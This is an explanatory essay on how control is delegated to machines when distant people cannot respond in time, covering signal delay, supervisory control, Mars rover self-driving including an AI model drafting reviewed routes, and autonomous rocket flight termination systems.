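# When remote humans cannot act in time: how autonomy is delegated and limited in drones, vehicles, trading, cyber defence and space

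## Why a distant person may be unable to control a machine

In remote control, sensors on a machine send a picture or readings to a distant person, who decides what to do and sends back a command. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, dates the first modern systems to about 1945, when operators at Argonne National Laboratory began using mechanical arms to handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Over a few metres, the signal takes no noticeable time. But the command may arrive too late if the distance is long, the radio link is bad, or one person is minding many machines. People then have to leave the machine idle or let it act alone within limits. They have let machines act alone on Mars, in rocket launches, on city streets, in financial markets, in computer networks and in war.

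### The time-budget condition

Whether a distant person can control a machine comes down to a sum:

*sensing time + signal time to the person + human decision time + signal time back + time for the machine to act < time budget*

The time budget is the time from when sensors can first detect a hazard until action no longer helps. Latency is the signal delay, measured from an event at the machine until the signal reaches the person (one-way) or until the person's reply reaches the machine (round trip).

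None of these terms is constant. In their work on remote driving, Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) note that communication delay changes with location, network congestion and the weather, and that reaction time differs between operators and between situations. The vehicle's perception and actuators add further delay. These delays are fiddly to measure. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) explains that timing the video from camera to screen misses the delay between a command and the vehicle's response. Engineers therefore have to time that part separately.

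A car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres per second. If the signal takes 250 milliseconds each way and the remote driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels about 27 metres in the 2 seconds before it responds, not counting sensing and actuation times. The 1.5 seconds is an assumption, and is probably too short for someone who has been watching an empty road for an hour.

Suppose a pedestrian is in the road 35 metres ahead. Under firm braking, say 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 13 metres to stop, which leaves 22 metres, or 1.65 seconds, in which to start braking. A driver in the seat with the same 1.5-second reaction just manages it. The remote driver brakes a third of a second too late to avoid the pedestrian, though braking still softens the impact. If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the time available falls to about 1.3 seconds and neither driver can stop in time,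 so a faster radio link would not prevent the collision.

A radio signal takes a little over 3 minutes to reach Mars at its closest approach, which NASA puts at about 35 million miles, and about 22 minutes at its farthest. A message and an instant reply therefore take roughly 6 to 44 minutes. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* describes a day when the Mars Express orbiter's controllers were about 13 light-minutes from Mars. They would learn of a fault 13 minutes after it happened, and their response would take another 13 minutes to arrive. During the longest round trip, a vehicle moving at one centimetre per second would travel about 26 metres.

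Steering is a series of small corrections, each depending on the result of the last, so it suffers from shorter delays than the single decision assumed in the sum. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot slowed down and lost accuracy once the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. The experiment was small; its statistics imply ten participants. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated runs in which lane keeping held up well until the one-way video delay reached about 150 milliseconds and had collapsed by 225. The driver was a simple control program on a road without traffic, so the exact threshold may not carry over to people. Real networks have delays in this range. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled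 Vehicles* (2026) reports measured delays of about 100 milliseconds from operator to vehicle and 300 milliseconds back over a working wireless link.

Jitter, or variation in latency, makes steering even harder because a driver can learn to allow for a steady lag but hardly for one that keeps changing. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which indicate that remote driving tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones.

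### Delay, a broken link and too many decisions

Delay is only one reason for letting a machine act alone. The link can also be lost in a tunnel, when an antenna fails, or when the Sun passes between Earth and Mars, which happens about every 26 months. McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, found a disruption of two to three weeks in every mission plan they modelled. Operators of robotic spacecraft prepare by suspending work and putting the spacecraft into a planned safe mode. A relay spacecraft well to one side of the Sun would keep the link open, but the detour would add about five minutes to the one-way delay.

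Mission planners know the dates of these blackouts years ahead. Jamming, deliberate radio interference that cuts or degrades the link between a machine and its operator, comes without warning and often when the operator needs the link most, as drone crews in Ukraine have found. While the link is down, the signal delay has no upper limit and the operator cannot control the machine.

The remaining cause is that there may be more decisions than the available people can make, whatever their distance from the machine. Suppose a system refers 600 decisions an hour to people, and each takes one person a minute. Ten people working without a break can just keep up. With nine, the queue grows by 60 decisions an hour, and after the first hour a new one waits nearly seven minutes before anyone looks at it. That wait is part of the human decision time, even if the person then decides at once.

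A system's error rate is also a poor guide to how many people it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of software agents built on language models, cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

The causes are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. Hiring more staff can shorten a queue but not the signal delay to Mars, and a radio that resists jamming does not help an analyst who has a thousand alerts to review.

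### Move and wait

William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied the effect of delay on remote manipulation at MIT in the early 1960s, when engineers were thinking about working on the Moon from Earth. In the experiment reported in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963), people could still grasp a small block with a simple manipulator under delays of up to 3.2 seconds, but they did it more slowly. Some had supposed that delay would make such work impossible, according to McCandlish's *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967).

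Ferrell (1965) went on to study more complex tasks in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*. Most operators adopted the same strategy without instruction. They made a move, stopped, waited one round trip to see the result, and then made the next move. This made the completion time predictable. If a task takes *T* without delay and needs *N* separate moves, then with a round-trip delay *D* it takes roughly *T* + *N* × *D*, plus a little reaction time at each stop. A ten-move task that takes 20 seconds at close range would take about 46 seconds on the Moon, where the delay is 2.6 seconds. On Mars at its closest, it would take over an hour.

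Ferrell's rudimentary manipulator moved in two directions and could grasp. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) repeated the test with an arm that copied the motions of a human arm and hand. To delay the camera picture by 3.5 seconds, Black recorded it on one video recorder and ran the tape to a second recorder 26 inches away, which played it back to the operator. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Moving and waiting worked again, and the time taken again grew in proportion to the number of waits. The delay hurt performance most during final positioning, which had to be precise.

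All of this assumes that the task can wait. A block stays put while the operator watches delayed video, but traffic keeps moving and a wounded patient keeps bleeding. In a later experiment on remote surgery, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, subjects guided a robot arm along a path under delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They too began to move and pause, and the experimenters had to impose a time limit and a set pace to stop them from pausing.

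Operators can also cope with delay by using a forecast of the machine's position. In *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966) had thirty people use a predictor to steer a simulated vehicle at 2 to 5 mph under the Moon's 2.6-second delay. The vehicle moves between 2.3 and 5.8 metres in that time. A predictor can show where the vehicle will be after the delay, but not whether there is a rock ahead that is not yet in the camera's view.

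### Supervisory control

Because every move adds one delay, Ferrell and Sheridan wanted the operator to order bigger moves. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, an article in IEEE Spectrum (1967), they proposed putting a computer at the far end to handle the fast work of sensing and correcting. The person would set a series of subgoals for it, adjust its settings now and then, and step in when a task exceeded its limited abilities. A second computer, beside the operator, would model the remote machine and predict its behaviour without delay. They called this arrangement supervisory control.

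They did not have only distance in mind. The article lists the circumstances in which direct control suffers as an operator with a handicap or with other tasks to attend to, a signal weakened by noise or lack of power, and a long transmission delay. That is close to the list of causes above. (The article also gives 188 seconds as the minimum loop delay for Mars. This is really the one-way time, so the case for supervisory control there was twice as strong as its authors thought.)

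Early trials of supervisory control were modestly encouraging. McCandlish gave operators three automatic routines for a simulated task: pick up the block, find the hole, and lower the block into it. The routines reduced the strain on operators more than they saved time, and they required more training. Operators also liked to check a routine while it ran to make sure it was doing what they had intended. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, found an advantage for supervisory control both with a 3-second delay and with no delay.

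The no-delay result is more informative. Sheridan later wrote that supervisory control helps even over a perfect link, whenever avoiding a collision or a dropped object requires faster reactions than a distant human has. Engineers have therefore delegated control to machines sometimes because they had to and sometimes because it worked better, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which.

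### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms are usually used to describe the person's role in these arrangements. With a human in the loop, the machine may not take the action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one can intervene once the machine has started.

Writers use these terms differently, and the differences sometimes matter. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) writes "off the loop" for the last of these, which is harmless. But Cowen and Williams (2021) define the terms another way in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay on defence against very fast missiles. By their definitions, only a human in the loop can start and stop the automation, and a human on the loop controls only the planning. Two officials could therefore agree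 to keep a human on the loop and mean quite different things.

The labels also describe permissions, which are useful only if there is time to use them. A person who needs two seconds to press a stop button is out of the loop for a hazard that allows only one, whatever their official role. If the machine must instead wait for approval, a slow response means that it does not act in time. This delay is acceptable for a parked rover but not for an interceptor battery facing an incoming missile.

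A system that starts with a person in the loop may also end up without one, even if nobody ever decides that it should. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, describes how this happens when a program can repair a flaw in seconds. Waiting for approval becomes the slowest step, so organisations remove it. Meanwhile, people overseeing a system that is usually right stop checking it properly, a tendency known as automation bias.

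### Control set in advance

People who cannot act in time can decide beforehand what a machine may do alone. They can set an operating envelope, meaning limits of place, time, speed, size or target within which the machine may act alone. They can also give pre-authorisation, which is advance approval of a class of actions under stated conditions. For a delivery robot, the envelope might be one campus at walking pace, and the pre-authorisation might cover crossing a road when the signal is green.

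Designers also have to choose what the machine does when it loses its link or goes outside its operating limits. This fallback state might be stopping, returning or waiting. The safe mode of a spacecraft behind the Sun is one example. The choice can be difficult because stopping suits a rover, but an aeroplane cannot stop in flight and a car should not stop on a level crossing.

An override is any way for a person to halt, correct or take over from a machine after it has started. Unlike an envelope, a pre-authorisation or a fallback state, it has to satisfy the time-budget condition while events unfold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a stop button gives little protection to an operator who lacks information, training, physical access or time. It also recommends that a machine handing over control should show the person the hazard, the available actions and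 the time left to respond. In *Telesystems*, the roboticist Robin Murphy (2019) gives DarkStar, an uncrewed aircraft that crashed, as an example of a failed takeover. The satellite relay added a seven-second lag, the display suited engineers diagnosing faults rather than pilots flying, and even experts could not take over in time.

Some critics of autonomous weapons say that limits set in advance do not amount to human control, and want a person to oversee the system as it operates. Wood disagrees, and gives the example of a thermostat that its owner can set only in the morning. The owner cannot adjust it for the rest of the day, but it still does what the owner wanted. If a visiting colleague falls ill in cold rooms and the owner forgot this when setting the temperature, Wood's view is that the thermostat was under control throughout and the owner is to blame. Wood seems right about the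 blame, but the colleague was not protected, because limits set in advance protect people only from what somebody foresaw.

Delegation can also look more inevitable than it is. Nobody can change the speed of light, but people can often change the time budget. If the car in the earlier example does 15 mph instead of 30, a pedestrian 35 metres away leaves about 4.7 seconds in which to start braking, more than twice what the remote driver needs. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of what automated systems do until people can supervise it. However, a slow taxi loses customers, and a slow cyber defence may fail to protect the network. Relays and sturdier radios cost money, and sending a person closer brings back the danger and expense that made a remote machine attractive. These drawbacks may well justify letting the machine act alone, but somebody has to weigh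 them for each machine and ask whether people could have slowed the task, protected the link, moved closer or declined the task.

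## Mars rovers that drive themselves between daily instructions

Operators on Earth cannot steer a Mars rover in real time, but they can choose how much of the driving to hand over. They can pick out a path in photographs for the rover to follow, or give it a more distant goal and let it find its own way. NASA's two working Mars rovers are mechanically almost identical and have the same signal delay, yet Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has covered only about 6.2% of its distance autonomously. Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, had covered about 90% that way by 28 October 2024. Both figures appear in IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), which covers a November 2025 paper in IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics on Perseverance's Enhanced Autonomous Navigation software.

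### One day's drive

Perseverance normally gets one set of instructions each Martian day, or sol, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. Planners at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California start with images from orbit and pictures the rover took at its last stop. They lay out a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). For long drives they also draw keep-in zones around safe ground and keep-out zones around possible hazards such as sand. The rover's software can find rocks and steep slopes by itself but does not detect sand, so, as NASA explains, the planners mark it by hand.

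The team runs the commands through a simulation of the rover before sending them to Mars. According to *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020), the commands then travel directly from the Deep Space Network, NASA's set of large antennas, to an antenna on the rover. The rover waits until its motors are warm enough, drives, and returns its results over a faster link through a spacecraft orbiting Mars. The planners find out how far it got only when those results arrive, hours after the drive began.

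In practice, the delay is therefore about a day, much longer than the signal's round trip. It is longer still at weekends and on holidays, when the team sends one plan for several sols. A year into the mission, the rover drove 509.75 metres under a three-sol plan, then the record for a drive without intervention from Earth.

### How the rover picks a path

The onboard software works in a cycle that repeats about every metre. Two cameras on the rover's mast photograph the ground ahead. A co-processor finds the same patch of ground in both pictures and calculates its distance from the difference in its position between them. The software combines many of these distances into a map of ground heights around the rover. The co-processor also compares each pair of pictures with the previous pair to measure how far the rover has moved. Engineers call this visual odometry, and they need it because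 the wheels slip, so counting their turns gives the wrong distance.

Next the software considers about 1,700 paths, most of them within 6 metres of the rover, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness. It then has to check that the rover will not tip over or scrape its underside on a rock. This check is slow, so the software starts with the top-ranked path and works down the list only until one passes, as *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) explains.

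An exact check would have to simulate how all six wheels and the suspension settle on the ground at every point, which is too much for a radiation-hardened processor about as powerful as a late-1990s iMac. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and Matheron, 2018) describes a faster method. For each wheel, the software draws a box around the area where the wheel might end up and finds the highest and lowest ground inside it. From those heights it calculates the worst possible tilt and suspension angles, and the smallest possible gap under the belly. If the worst case is acceptable, the rover may take the path. The boxes are larger on slopes, where the rover may slip, and further along the path. Because the software assumes the worst case, it rejects some paths that would have been safe.

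Perseverance does all this while moving, planning each step as it drives the one before. The newest pictures used in a decision were therefore taken two steps earlier, so the software checks the chosen step again just before the rover takes it. If no path passes, the drive ends and the planners on Earth have to find a way forward.

Curiosity has to stop between steps to compute. It averages about 103 metres an hour when it drives to a waypoint without using its cameras, but only 11.3 when it uses them both to measure its motion and to avoid hazards. Its planners seldom found this use of the cameras worth the time and power. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, gives Perseverance's average speeds as 93 metres an hour when the rover chooses its own path and 82 when it follows one planned on Earth. Letting it choose takes no longer, so the team often does. Better hardware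 and software made this possible, while the signal delay stayed the same.

The 90% figure depends on a broad definition of "autonomous" driving. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, includes stretches where the rover mapped the terrain but followed the planners' path regardless of what the map showed. According to Maimone and colleagues, the rover had driven 42.3 kilometres by 11 December 2025, over 90% of it autonomously in this broad sense, but it had chosen its own way around obstacles for only about 75%, which is still twelve times Curiosity's share. In October 2026, Perseverance passed the Opportunity rover's distance record, reaching 45.22 kilometres according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

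### Limits, stops and safe mode

Waypoints and keep-out zones limit where the rover may go, and other limits apply wherever it is. When Perseverance landed, its software would not plan a path on a slope steeper than 16 degrees, a cautious figure that engineers took from a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. As a backstop, the rover checks its measured tilt eight times a second against a maximum of 25 degrees. The original slip limit for self-driving was 60%, at which the rover advances four metres while its wheels turn through ten. Each drive also has a cut-off time, and the team expects most self-driven routes to end when that time is reached, with the rover having gone as far as it could.

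In March 2024, the rover entered rocky, sloping ground where its software repeatedly found no path that met the limits. For two months the planners took over and sent it only as far as they could see in its pictures. These 35 drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres when the rover found its own way. The planners were using Ferrell's move-and-wait strategy, with a wait of at least a day after each move.

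The engineers responded by raising the planning limit on tilt to 20 degrees and later to 24, and by cutting the required gap under the rover's belly from 25 centimetres to 20. Before raising the limit to 24, they ran thousands of simulated drives to check that the rover would stay safe. They did not change the 25-degree backstop. The rover stopped running out of permitted paths, but it could now attempt steep, loose ground, where four out of five drives in the following weeks ended early because of slip.

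Planners sometimes switch off a protection that is delaying the rover unnecessarily. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, and two drives stopped early. For the third drive, the planners disabled the usual stop, which is meant to protect the rover on treacherous ground, and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground had proved firm, and they knew from the rover's design specifications that it could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without progress. Visual odometry kept failing for another 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more visible features.

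Each of these stops ends the drive but leaves the rest of the rover working. When a problem is more serious, such as a computer fault that the software cannot clear, a spacecraft goes into safe mode. It drops its planned activities, keeps itself powered, warm and able to communicate, and waits for engineers on Earth to diagnose the fault, which can take days.

Perseverance can usually wait that long. In January 2025, wildfires near Los Angeles forced JPL to close to all but emergency staff, and the team suspended rover operations for twelve days, then resumed the mission when people returned.

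### Losing track of position

When a rover tracks its position by measuring its own motion, its estimate gradually becomes less accurate because small errors accumulate. The planners draw their keep-out zones on a map made from orbit, so a rover that may be five metres from its estimated position has to stay five metres further from every zone. The software therefore enlarges the dangerous areas and shrinks the safe ones as the drive goes on. Eventually it may find no permitted path, and the drive ends early.

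Suppose the planners leave a corridor 30 metres wide between two patches of sand, and the uncertainty grows by 3% of the distance driven. After 500 metres, each patch has spread by 15 metres on the rover's map, which closes the corridor even though the ground is still as passable as before.

Until 2026, specialists on Earth had to match the rover's pictures to the orbital map before each new drive plan and send it a corrected position. The rover could avoid rocks on its own, but it had to wait for the next exchange with Earth to find out where it was.

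Perseverance can now match its pictures to an orbital map itself. On 2 February 2026, after driving itself 159 metres, it took five pairs of pictures, converted them into an overhead view and compared this with the stored map. The calculation takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within about 25 centimetres, according to IT-Online. The rover can then reduce the uncertainty about its position that has built up and keep driving.

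The rover runs this calculation on a commercial processor that JPL installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is more than twenty times faster than the rover's main computers, but its memory is not hardened against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 bits that could not reliably hold their value. They blocked off the faulty parts and had the rover repeat each calculation and accept a position only if two results agreed to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February, the first attempt failed with a memory error and the next two agreed. A wrong position could be worse than an uncertain one, because the rover would trim its safety margins and drive towards a hazard that its planners had marked.

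NASA describes the result as the ability to drive "potentially unlimited distances without calling home". This slightly overstates the rover's independence, because the map on board in February covered about a square kilometre, and the rover cannot match its pictures to anything beyond the map's edge. It also still relies on people to mark the sand.

### Routes planned by an AI model

In December 2025, JPL's engineers also tried delegating part of the work done on Earth. They had Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic that can interpret images, plan two drives using orbital pictures, slope data and material from their years of driving the rover. The model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, built a path from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

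The engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to predict its position and any hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

JPL's announcement describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the rover's drivers changed part of it. They did so because pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor. Anthropic calls the changes minor, and perhaps they were, but planners are there to notice things like sand beside a narrow corridor.

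According to Anthropic, the engineers expect this method to halve the time route planning takes. Two drives are too few to show how often the model would produce a bad route, or how often tired reviewers would miss one. The risk was small, however, because the model had no part in urgent decisions. It drafted a plan on Earth, people had time to check and correct it, and the rover still had its own software for avoiding obstacles between waypoints. The planners were in the loop while the route was being planned but, as on any other drive, not once the rover set off.

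### When stopping is safe

Delegation works on Mars mainly because the rover can nearly always stop safely. Its top speed is 4.2 centimetres per second, and almost nothing around it moves. Once it has stopped, the next decision can usually wait for days, so a daily exchange with Earth is quick enough. It has no pedestrians to avoid, and nobody is trying to jam its radio or deceive its cameras. A mistake could wreck an expensive rover, but the loss would fall on the people who chose to take the risk.

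Stopping does not undo every mistake. In 2009, an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. Perseverance came across similar ground at Midtoya, where its wheel slip exceeded 94% on slopes of around 20 degrees. The scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock they wanted to study, which they could do because there were other rocks to study.

A rover has no safe mode to fall back on during landing, because it would crash if it stopped to wait for instructions. Perseverance took about seven minutes to get from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground, and its radio signal took more than eleven minutes to reach Earth. When controllers heard that the descent had begun, the rover had already been on the surface for about four minutes, so they could not have overridden anything it did on the way down.

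Engineers could control the landing only in advance. They chose the landing area and gave the spacecraft a map with the dangerous spots marked. On the way down, the spacecraft matched pictures of the ground to the map and steered for the safest place within reach. The co-processor that did the matching now helps the rover drive.

In October 2016, the software on ESA's Schiaparelli Mars lander wrongly calculated that the lander was below ground level when it was still about 3.7 kilometres up. The lander released its parachute, fired its thrusters for only a few seconds and fell. Controllers could not intervene and could only work out the cause afterwards.

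## Rockets that decide for themselves when to self-destruct

A rocket climbing away from Florida is close enough for people to override by radio, unlike the Schiaparelli lander. Traditionally, that override has been an order to destroy the rocket, because a large launcher carries hundreds of tonnes of propellant and could kill bystanders if it strayed towards a town. On many launches, an onboard computer called an autonomous flight safety system now decides whether to give that order, and no person can veto its decision.

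### The officer and the button

Under the older arrangement, a range safety officer sat in a control room watching radar tracks and data from the rocket. A display showed where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment, and a map showed the lines that this point should not cross. If the point crossed a line, the officer sent one radio command to arm the termination system and another to fire it. Explosive charges then split the propellant tanks or, on some rockets, valves shut off the engines.

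In August 1998, a Titan IV lost control about 40 seconds after leaving Cape Canaveral, when an exposed wire short-circuited its guidance computer. Safety staff destroyed the rocket 45 seconds into the flight, according to the journalist O'Callaghan in Aerospace America.

Parts of this arrangement were already automatic. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), the US standard RCC 319, describes sensors that fire the charges if the rocket breaks apart, and an optional fail-safe that fires them if the radio link is lost for too long. By contrast, a rover that loses contact can stop and wait.

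In 2017, a SpaceX Falcon 9 flew from Cape Canaveral with no officer standing by to trigger its self-destruct. Wayne Monteith, the Air Force commander who approved the flight, told O'Callaghan that it was "very tense".

### Where the rocket would land

The onboard computer uses the same quantity as the officer's display, the instantaneous impact point, which is where the rocket would hit the ground if its thrust stopped now. The computer calculates this point from the rocket's position and velocity, which it gets from at least two independent sources, such as satellite navigation and inertial sensors that measure the rocket's motion. Designers duplicate the computers, batteries and wiring and mount them apart, so that one failure should not disable them all.

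The computer compares the impact point and other readings with rules that engineers load before launch. In *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, explains how to write these rules. The most common rules are a line on the map that the impact point may not cross, and upper and lower limits on altitude at each distance from the launch site. A rocket that climbs straight up when it should be heading out to sea breaks the upper limit.

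Other rules act as gates. Before the impact point reaches a populated coast, the computer checks that the rocket is working properly, for example that its engines are producing the expected thrust. It lets a working rocket continue and destroys a failing one while the debris will still fall in the sea. The last gate tests whether the rocket can reach an orbit that stays above 70 nautical miles. Operators usually switch the destruct system off before orbit, because an accidental firing in orbit would leave debris circling the Earth.

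The hardest rules to write concern missing data. If the computer loses track of the rocket's position, the rocket may be flying perfectly with a faulty sensor, or it may have turned towards a city. The computer cannot tell which, and destroying the rocket would add danger in the first case but reduce it in the second. Engineers therefore set a time limit based on how quickly a failing rocket could get from its last known position to a boundary. If the data have not returned by then, the computer destroys the rocket. If the rocket was already badly off course, the computer destroys it immediately. If debris would fall on a populated area, the computer waits until a normally flying rocket would have passed that area.

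### What a few seconds cost

Suppose a rocket is 50 kilometres up and climbing at 1,000 metres per second. If its engines stopped, it would coast upwards, fall back and reach the ground after about four minutes, ignoring air resistance. Now suppose a guidance fault makes the engines push it sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. Each second of thrust adds 20 metres per second of sideways speed, which the rocket keeps throughout its fall. For every second that the engines keep running, the impact point moves

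*20 metres per second × 240 seconds = 4.8 kilometres*

Brian Hall of NASA told O’Callaghan that a human operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide. In that time the impact point moves 14 to 24 kilometres. The Range Commanders Council gives 250 milliseconds as an acceptable maximum delay between a termination command and the resulting action at most ranges. The impact point moves 1.2 kilometres in that time.

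The comparison slightly overstates the computer's advantage, because its sensors also take time. Some ranges also train officers to trigger the self-destruct before the rocket reaches the boundary, which can make their effective delay negative. That helps when a rocket drifts slowly towards the boundary, but not when it turns suddenly.

Planners have to allow for the time the system takes to act when they place the limits. In an FAA example, a rocket flies from Virginia towards South America, and 230 seconds after launch is the last moment when its debris would miss land. If the system takes two seconds to act, the gate has to be at 228 seconds. A slower system needs its limits further from the coast, which may rule out some useful flight paths.

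### More launches from the same site

Automation also made launches quicker and cheaper to organise. Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel whose company sells services to spaceports, told O'Callaghan that staff often needed 72 hours to set up the ground equipment for a different rocket. At that pace, a range that changed rockets before every launch could launch little more than twice a week. SpaceX alone was launching once or twice a week in 2023, which Catledge thought would be very difficult without autonomous systems.

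An onboard computer also keeps working after the rocket has passed over the horizon from the ground antennas. This made unusual routes possible, such as flying south from Cape Canaveral. NASA has written its own software for these systems, flown it on a Rocket Lab rocket and released it for other companies to build on.

Letting rockets decide when to self-destruct was largely a choice. Officers had done the job for decades, and the launch ranges could have kept them by accepting fewer launches, wider safety margins and more ground stations.

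### Who approves the rules

The FAA's licensing rules, known as Part 450, set the standard for a destruct system according to the harm a failure could do without the system. They measure that harm in conditional expected casualties, the average number of people a particular failure would hurt if it happened. If debris from a break-up would injure anyone within a total area of 5,000 square metres (0.005 square kilometres), and 50 people live per square kilometre where it falls, the expected number is 0.005 × 50, or 0.25. Over land with one person per square kilometre, it is 0.005.

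Above 0.01, Part 450 requires a highly reliable system, and the FAA accepts following RCC 319 as a way to provide one. Between 0.001 and 0.01, the standard is less demanding, which should let less dangerous rockets carry cheaper systems, according to FAA slides (2021). The agency's guidance for this lower tier in the Federal Register (2025) covers the termination hardware of single-use systems but not the software in an autonomous unit.

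RCC 319 requires a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. The Range Commanders Council treats this requirement as met if the system follows the standard's design rules and passes its component tests and pre-flight checks. The FAA then allows analysts to use 99.9% in their risk calculations. The figure is partly a convention, because proving it by testing alone would mean firing the system nearly 3,000 times in a row without a failure, which nobody does. It also depends on the tests resembling what happens in flight.

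To set the flight rules, engineers simulate the fastest turns a failing rocket could make and choose limits that would destroy a rocket that is failing this way but not one that is flying normally. They must also show that destroying the rocket would not put the public at more risk than letting it continue. The FAA reviews this method for a representative mission, and the operator uses the same method for later ones.

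Independent reviewers check the software, including its response to faults such as a single corrupted bit of memory. Before launch, engineers feed simulated flight data into the finished system on the rocket to see whether it fires when it should. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* page lists test cases for the file that holds a mission's rules. Under RCC 319, an autonomous system may replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. People still authorise the destruction of a rocket, but in general terms and before launch.

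### Starship, 20 April 2023

SpaceX's Starship and its Super Heavy booster first flew together from Texas on 20 April 2023. The rocket left its planned path and began to tumble, and the autonomous system issued a destruct command. The decision was correct, but the command did not break the rocket apart.

The FAA (2023) wrote to SpaceX about "an unexpected delay" before the vehicle broke up. O'Callaghan puts the delay at 40 seconds, while Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said it was nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023). An engineer who studied the video frame by frame noticed gas venting just after three minutes into the flight, possibly from the charges going off. SpaceX said all the detonators fired as expected. Musk thought the explosive cord had been too short to rupture the tanks quickly, and that thicker air lower down had helped tear the rocket apart.

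This system could have passed a test that measured only the time until the charges fired. The FAA's guidance counts the delay until the abort has taken effect, for example when the impact point stops moving. This measure is more useful because the rocket can endanger people on the ground until it stops flying, even after its computer has ordered the abort. The wreckage fell into the Gulf of Mexico and the delay hurt nobody. The same delay soon after lift-off, with spectators nearby, could have been disastrous.

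The FAA required an investigation, which produced 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX's licence had covered only one launch. To fly again, the company had to apply for a modification and show that it had carried out the corrective actions. It upgraded the destruct system, and on the second test, in November 2023, the system fired on the upper stage and the stage broke up.

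In later losses, it was harder to tell from the ground what had happened. In January 2025, SpaceX lost contact with the upper stage during the seventh Starship test, before the stage exploded. ProPublica reports that airline pilots saw the burning debris. Scientific American's *SpaceX Starship Explosion Likely Caused by Propellant Leak, Elon Musk Says* reports SpaceX's statement that the ship had stayed within its launch corridor and that any surviving debris would have fallen in the designated hazard area. The company later concluded that the safety system had fired after contact was lost. Dunn (2025) reported in *SpaceX's latest Starship test flight ends with another explosion* that when the next ship broke up in March, nobody immediately knew whether its system had fired.

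For the fifteenth test, on 13 November 2026, SpaceX had planned to catch the booster at the launch pad but diverted it to the sea for safety reasons, according to Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*. The booster was lost. The next day, the launch tower's arms caught the ship on its return from orbit for the first time, as described in PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026).

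### No veto

Unlike stop functions in other fields, which usually leave a machine that people can restart, a rocket's destruct system is final. RCC 319 requires termination to be irrevocable once it begins. An officer who doubts the display can at least hesitate before starting it.

Hesitating to destroy a stray rocket has worked poorly as a safeguard, though there are few cases. In 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course at lift-off and crashed near a village. According to Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer whom O'Callaghan interviewed, China chose not to fire the destruct system for fear of hitting valuable buildings. The government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. People have also destroyed rockets by mistake. In May 2017, a safety officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing the rocket's data. The company traced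 the data loss to a programming error in ground equipment that an onboard system would not have needed.

An officer can use judgment when a rocket fails in a way that nobody foresaw. Ranges with human officers usually have a rule for rockets that are "obviously erratic", but a computer cannot apply it until somebody defines it in numbers. The FAA values the rule for unforeseen failures but does not let operators rely on it for foreseeable ones, because nobody can say exactly when a rocket would violate it.

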